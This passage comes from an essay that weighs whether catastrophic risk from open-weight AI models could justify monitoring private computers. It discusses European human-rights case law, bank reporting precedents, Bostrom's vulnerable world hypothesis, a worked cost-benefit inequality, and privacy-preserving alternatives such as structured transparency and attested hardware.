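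The rule covers companies that carry or host other people's information. It would protect Hugging Face from an order to watch everything its users do, but it may not cover a company that supplies the operating system on a home computer. The EU could also change the rule by passing another law. Privacy and data protection are harder to set aside, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees them and courts can strike down laws that restrict them more than necessary.

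The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, considered encryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* in February 2024. Russian law required messaging services to keep users' messages for up to six months and give the security services the means to decrypt them. In 2017 the authorities demanded this of Telegram for six users suspected of terrorism-related activity. Telegram refused, saying it could not comply without weakening encryption for everybody. Anton Podchasov, another user, took the case to the European court.

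The court ruled that Russia had violated the right to private life. It objected to the storage of everyone's messages and to the security services' access without adequate safeguards. It also found that requiring the decryption of end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate, because complying would weaken protection for users who were not under suspicion. The judges pointed out that police had other ways to investigate.

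A scanner that looked only for model files would not decrypt anyone's messages, so a government could argue that the ruling doesn't apply. The ruling's reasoning would still be a serious obstacle, since the scanner would also affect everybody in order to find a few people. The argument for scanning would be strongest if the list contained only extremely dangerous models, the scanner sent nothing from the computer unless it found a match, and less intrusive measures had failed. The ruling also matters in the UK, which has left the EU but is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

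### Why bank reporting is a poor precedent for home computers

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 already requires banks to monitor their customers for the government. They must keep records of customers and transactions and report some transactions, including cash transactions above $10,000. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974. De Mello Barreto explains that the records covered particular kinds of transaction and had a clear connection to law enforcement, and that the government needed legal process to see them.

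US law gives online services a narrower duty. They must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but they don't have to look for it. As one appeals court put it, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". The weakness of this arrangement is that a company can avoid having anything to report by not looking.

Both precedents could work for companies that host AI models or rent out chips, since they already deal directly with each customer. De Mello Barreto would limit such duties to the most dangerous kinds of misuse, because conversations are much more personal than payments. A fixed limit can also widen a rule over time. The $10,000 threshold for bank reports stayed the same for more than 50 years while prices rose about sevenfold, so banks had to report many transactions that would once have been too small.

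Neither precedent fits a model on a home computer. A bank has to see a payment to process it, but no company takes part when somebody uses a local model. De Mello Barreto accepts that models running on users' own devices would be beyond providers' reach, and notes that strict reporting duties might encourage companies to move their services onto those devices. To get the equivalent of a bank report from a home computer, a government would first have to install monitoring on it. That would create a duty to search people's own machines, which neither the bank law nor the reporting law for online services imposes.

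## Whether the danger could justify the surveillance

A great enough danger could justify even these harms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that the world may one day face such a danger. It is about technology in general, not open-weight models, but a model file that anyone can copy is a good example of an invention nobody can take back.

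### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm or have mixed effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

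His main example is "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could close every physics department, but someone would still work out the method or leak it. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. Before long, a few people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

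The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states can't watch and stop individuals reliably enough to make a serious crime virtually impossible;
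- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake;
- people's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He calls those few people the "apocalyptic residual". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

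Even if the residual is only one person in a million, about 8,200 people would use such a weapon, and the threat of prison would not deter them. The weapon doesn't have to be as easy to make as the glass bomb. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. An open model would create that kind of danger only if it gave such a team the skill it lacked and the team could also get the materials.

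Huemer (2020), a philosopher who had seen no very strong argument against libertarianism, reluctantly reaches a similar position in *The Case for Tyranny*. He expects technology to keep becoming more powerful and cheaper while remaining open to misuse, until one person can destroy everything. Restricting particular technologies may fail because nobody can foresee every threat. He also doubts that defences would work, because destroying things usually costs less than protecting them. He recounts that during the Cold War the US defense secretary told the Soviets that America would answer a missile shield by building more missiles. Huemer ends by asking readers for a better solution than monitoring everyone, including government officials.

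His point about defence may not apply to hacking. A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of computers at almost no extra cost, which may give defenders an advantage they lack against missiles or biological viruses.

### What Bostrom sketches and what he endorses

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intense surveillance might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the name is deliberately Orwellian), which hangs around the neck and carries cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can record them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers.

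If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, he calculates, monitoring everybody would cost less than 1% of world output. For today's population, that comes to

8.2 billion × $140 ≈ $1.15 trillion a year

The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost to build now.

A camera that films the screen would capture most of what a file scanner misses. As Bostrom points out, the authorities would not have to break any encryption. They could also see what someone did on a computer that never went online. Fully controlling the models people run at home would probably require something close to this.

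He does not recommend building it. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He concludes that the hypothesis gives the world a reason to strengthen preventive policing and global governance, and that this reason grows stronger as the hypothesis becomes more probable. He doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against, which he says little about because they are already well known. He suggests much narrower first steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and tracking of key materials.

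Bostrom is more worried about timing. A surveillance system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. This concern applies less to open AI models, because dangerous abilities have usually appeared in closed models some months earlier. A few months is too little time to build universal surveillance but could be enough to test the next open models and withhold the dangerous ones.

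### The trade-off as an inequality

Monitoring private computers is worth it only if

a × L > C + b × T

Here a is the fall in the chance of catastrophe, and L is the loss a catastrophe would cause. C is the certain harm to liberty, including self-censorship and false accusations. The added chance of a lasting tyranny is b, and T is the loss that tyranny would cause.

As an example with invented numbers, let a catastrophe and a lasting tyranny each count as a loss of 100, and let the certain cost be 0.1. That is not a trivial cost. If the catastrophe killed 1.2 billion people, 0.1 would be as bad as 1.2 million deaths. Suppose that without monitoring there is a 2% chance over the next century that someone uses a model on a private computer to cause a catastrophe. Monitoring removes nine-tenths of that risk, or 1.8 percentage points, and raises the chance of tyranny by 1 point. Then

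benefit = 0.018 × 100 = 1.8

cost = 0.1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.1

Monitoring is worth it on these assumptions, but some changes reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Benefit | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Certain cost is five times as large | 1.8 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Monitoring adds 2 points to the chance of tyranny | 1.8 | 2.1 | No |
| Monitoring removes half the risk | 1.0 | 1.1 | No |
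| Monitoring removes 5% of the risk | 0.1 | 1.1 | No |

Of the harms from surveillance, the added chance of tyranny affects the result most. The answer changes once that chance passes 1.7 percentage points, whereas the certain harm would have to grow eightfold to change it. The added chance of tyranny is also the estimate with the least evidence behind it. Researchers can test what a model can do, and they have measured self-censorship, but no experiment can show how likely a future government is to abuse a system built today.

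Some writers argue that the stakes are so high that almost any precaution is justified. Huemer supposes that humanity could last another million years with 8 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years:

8 billion × 1,000,000 ÷ 80 = 100 trillion future lives

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. But a tyranny that lasted just as long would harm the same future people, so T grows with L. If the two losses are equally large, C becomes negligible and the test is whether a is greater than b. Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction could accept twice as much added risk of it. Enormous stakes therefore make ordinary losses of privacy look small, but they don't show that monitoring is worthwhile.

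### What incomplete enforcement does to the benefit

When some people evade a scanner, its benefit shrinks, but it still intrudes just as much on everyone else. It remains on a billion computers, where a later government could misuse it, even if the people it was meant to find have removed it.

The benefit may also shrink much faster than the number of people caught would suggest. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. Suppose 1,000 people would use a dangerous model for mass murder. Suppose also that the number needed for a catastrophe is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Then

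fall in risk = log(1 ÷ share of attackers who remain) ÷ log(1,000)

Stopping half of the 1,000 reduces the risk by 10%, and stopping 90% reduces it by a third. Stopping 5%, the share of determined offenders in the earlier example of a leaky ban, reduces it by less than 1%. To reduce the risk by 90%, as the worked example assumed, monitoring would have to stop 998 of the 1,000.

A file scanner is very unlikely to do that, because the most determined people are also the most likely to replace their operating system or stay offline. It would work better against casual misuse, but that does far less damage, so it is harder to justify searching every home to prevent it. Something like the Panopticon might stop the most determined people, but it would restrict liberty much more and carry a greater risk of tyranny.

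Monitoring would also have to cover every country, since an attacker could work from any country that refused it. Bostrom compares a state that refused, even out of respect for its citizens' privacy, to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Making such states comply would take something close to a world government.

### Caplan on lasting tyranny

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government might be the greater threat. In a chapter he quoted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He admitted the figure involved a lot of guesswork.

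The main totalitarian regimes of the past did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao's death, as Caplan noted on Econlib (2005). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes Caplan's argument that better surveillance and a single world government could make a future regime more durable. Bostrom accepts part of this argument, writing that a captured world government might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better system.

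Caplan particularly fears that exaggerated worries about disaster will become the reason for creating such a government. He argues that many twentieth-century problems turned out to be more tolerable than the drastic policies meant to solve them. Yet he also wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger.

His 5% is the whole risk of lasting tyranny, but b in the inequality is only the risk that monitoring adds. If monitoring raised the risk from 5% to 6%, b would be 1 percentage point, as in the worked example. If it raised the risk to only 5.1%, b would be 0.1 points, and monitoring would look much better. We can't tell from history which figure is closer to the truth. A scanner in one democracy would probably add much less risk than a worldwide system, but it would also prevent much less harm.

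### Howard on concentrated power

Power could also become concentrated in companies. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal to license the most advanced models. Howard, who favours open models, co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches people to build AI.

He argues that a powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. The only way to rule out misuse is to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service, but the people inside the company still have the full version. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Others will then try to steal the model or train a rival, which he thought would cost roughly $100 million. A licensing board might itself become the most powerful group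 in the world.

Howard also argues that controlling development would eventually mean controlling home computers, because people could connect their gaming machines to train a model together. He quotes Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher who studied how chips could help enforce limits on training. Shavit wrote that exhaustive enforcement would require policing people's personal computers, which he considered "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard replies that control would not work without such policing. Scattered machines can train a model together, but INTELLECT-1, which was trained that way in 2024, was far smaller than the leading models.

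Instead, Howard would regulate how people use AI. He would hold them liable for harm, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect that infrastructure directly. For example, he thinks that if attackers could use small DNA printers to make a pathogen, securing every printer would be a smaller and less invasive job than restricting every computer.

This is a strong argument for protecting physical bottlenecks first. Liability is a weaker answer to catastrophe, because it applies after the harm and doesn't deter someone who is prepared to die. Howard also argued that there was plenty of time, citing a forecast of less than a 1% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Progress since then makes that forecast hard to defend.

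His warning affects both sides of the inequality. Keeping the strongest models inside a few companies could make tyranny more likely and leave defenders without tools they need. But publishing weights also spreads power unevenly. The largest open models need a server that few people can afford, so a company or a state gains more from them than someone with a laptop does.

### Other replies to Bostrom

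In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn metaphor makes invention look random. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that governments could see which lines of research were dangerous and avoid them. He compares this to a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part in detail but knows which groups of parts tend to fail. A good map would let governments replace general surveillance with a few targeted controls. But it could also show attackers where to look, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can spread dangerous information.

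Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule pushes some people into the apocalyptic residual, so its size isn't fixed. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. If he is right, oppressive monitoring would create some of the attackers it was meant to stop, and so reduce risk less than planned. A novel is weak evidence for this, and he doesn't estimate how many people it affects. He presents both ideas more as additions to Bostrom's proposals than as criticisms.

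*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* goes further and argues that giving a global government such powers would probably increase the total risk to humanity's survival. A reader replied in a comment that Bostrom makes a narrower claim, that mass surveillance would be necessary only for something like a pathogen that one malicious person could use to kill billions. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that technology is making easy mass destruction more likely and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

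### Stopping dangerous training instead

Governments could avoid much of this trade-off by preventing anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model. Inspectors would watch large data centres instead of a billion homes, so the certain loss of liberty and the added risk of tyranny would both be far smaller. The benefit could also be greater, because there would be no such model for even a determined attacker to download.

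Bostrom thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. But he supports slowing particularly dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. He argues that delaying a dangerous technology by even a month could matter if it poses a risk every month until defences are ready.

A limit on training would spare governments the choice of whether to monitor home computers only while training a dangerous model took a large data centre. A worldwide limit would also need an international authority, which raises part of Caplan's concern again. But an authority that can inspect data centres has much less power over individuals than one that can search their computers.

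### Monitoring that reveals little

Another middle position is to accept some monitoring but limit what anyone learns from it. Bostrom describes a design called "structured transparency", in which each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision and the system runs only if several independent parties agree. Apple's abandoned plan for photographs had a similar limit, since the company could not open anything until an account had about 30 matches.

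Suppose five organisations each hold part of a key, and the system can search someone's data only if all five agree. If each has an independent 10% chance of falling under the control of a would-be tyrant, the chance that all five do is

0.1^5 = 1 in 100,000

If one government can replace the heads of all five, the chance could be close to 10%. Cryptography can enforce the rule that all five must agree, but it can't keep them independent.

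Gloria Z argues that people need not give up privacy, as a "freedom tax", to make AI services safe. Under her proposal, the company would run a program inside trusted hardware that put every request through a safety filter. Flagged requests would go to a second private system for a decision, and the program would keep a tamper-evident log of how much computation it used. To check how the service handled requests, an auditor would inspect the code and verify the chip's signed statement that it was running that code, without seeing anyone's conversations. She adds that the same method could show whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance.

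Using such hardware to enforce government rules is harder than using it to reassure customers. The signed statement has to cover everything that affects how the program behaves, including its settings. The security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's design, stressed that omissions from this statement are a source of vulnerabilities.

A statement about one program also doesn't show what else the machine is running. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, whose operator hides 1% of the computing power:

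100 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations a second

10^24 ÷ 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

The hidden work would take less than four months to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. Auditors would need other evidence, such as measurements of electricity use and network traffic. The operator also has physical access to the chips, which makes it easier to extract their keys and forge statements.

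### Turning limited monitoring into full monitoring

The main objection to these designs is that a government could easily expand them. Bostrom himself calls a surveillance system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could switch on only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law for years, Sanchez argued, the cameras would be hard to remove and too powerful in the wrong hands.

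The filter that Gloria Z proposes could be expanded in the same way. A government that had made companies check requests for help with biological weapons could order them to check for political dissent too, perhaps with only a small update. Outsiders could notice the change, because the code would be open to inspection and the chips would report which version they ran. That is a real advantage over a secret scanner, but customers still could not refuse the update if the law required every service to install it.

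Bostrom replies that a careful system built in calm times might keep a government from building a cruder one in a panic. He concedes that even a system that works as intended could inspire others without the same safeguards. The court order that extended BT's Cleanfeed to film piracy supports the objection more than his reply, though it also shows that such a system can expand openly and without leading to tyranny.

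These methods do little about a computer that its owner controls, because a person can run a model at home without anyone's approval. A government could require a signed statement from every computer that connects to the internet. That would push most people towards approved software but would not affect a computer that stayed offline.

Privacy-preserving monitoring is therefore best suited to hosted AI services and rented servers, including those most people need to run the largest open models. To use it on home computers, a government would first have to take control of the hardware from its owners. The owners' privacy would then depend on whoever could change the approved software.
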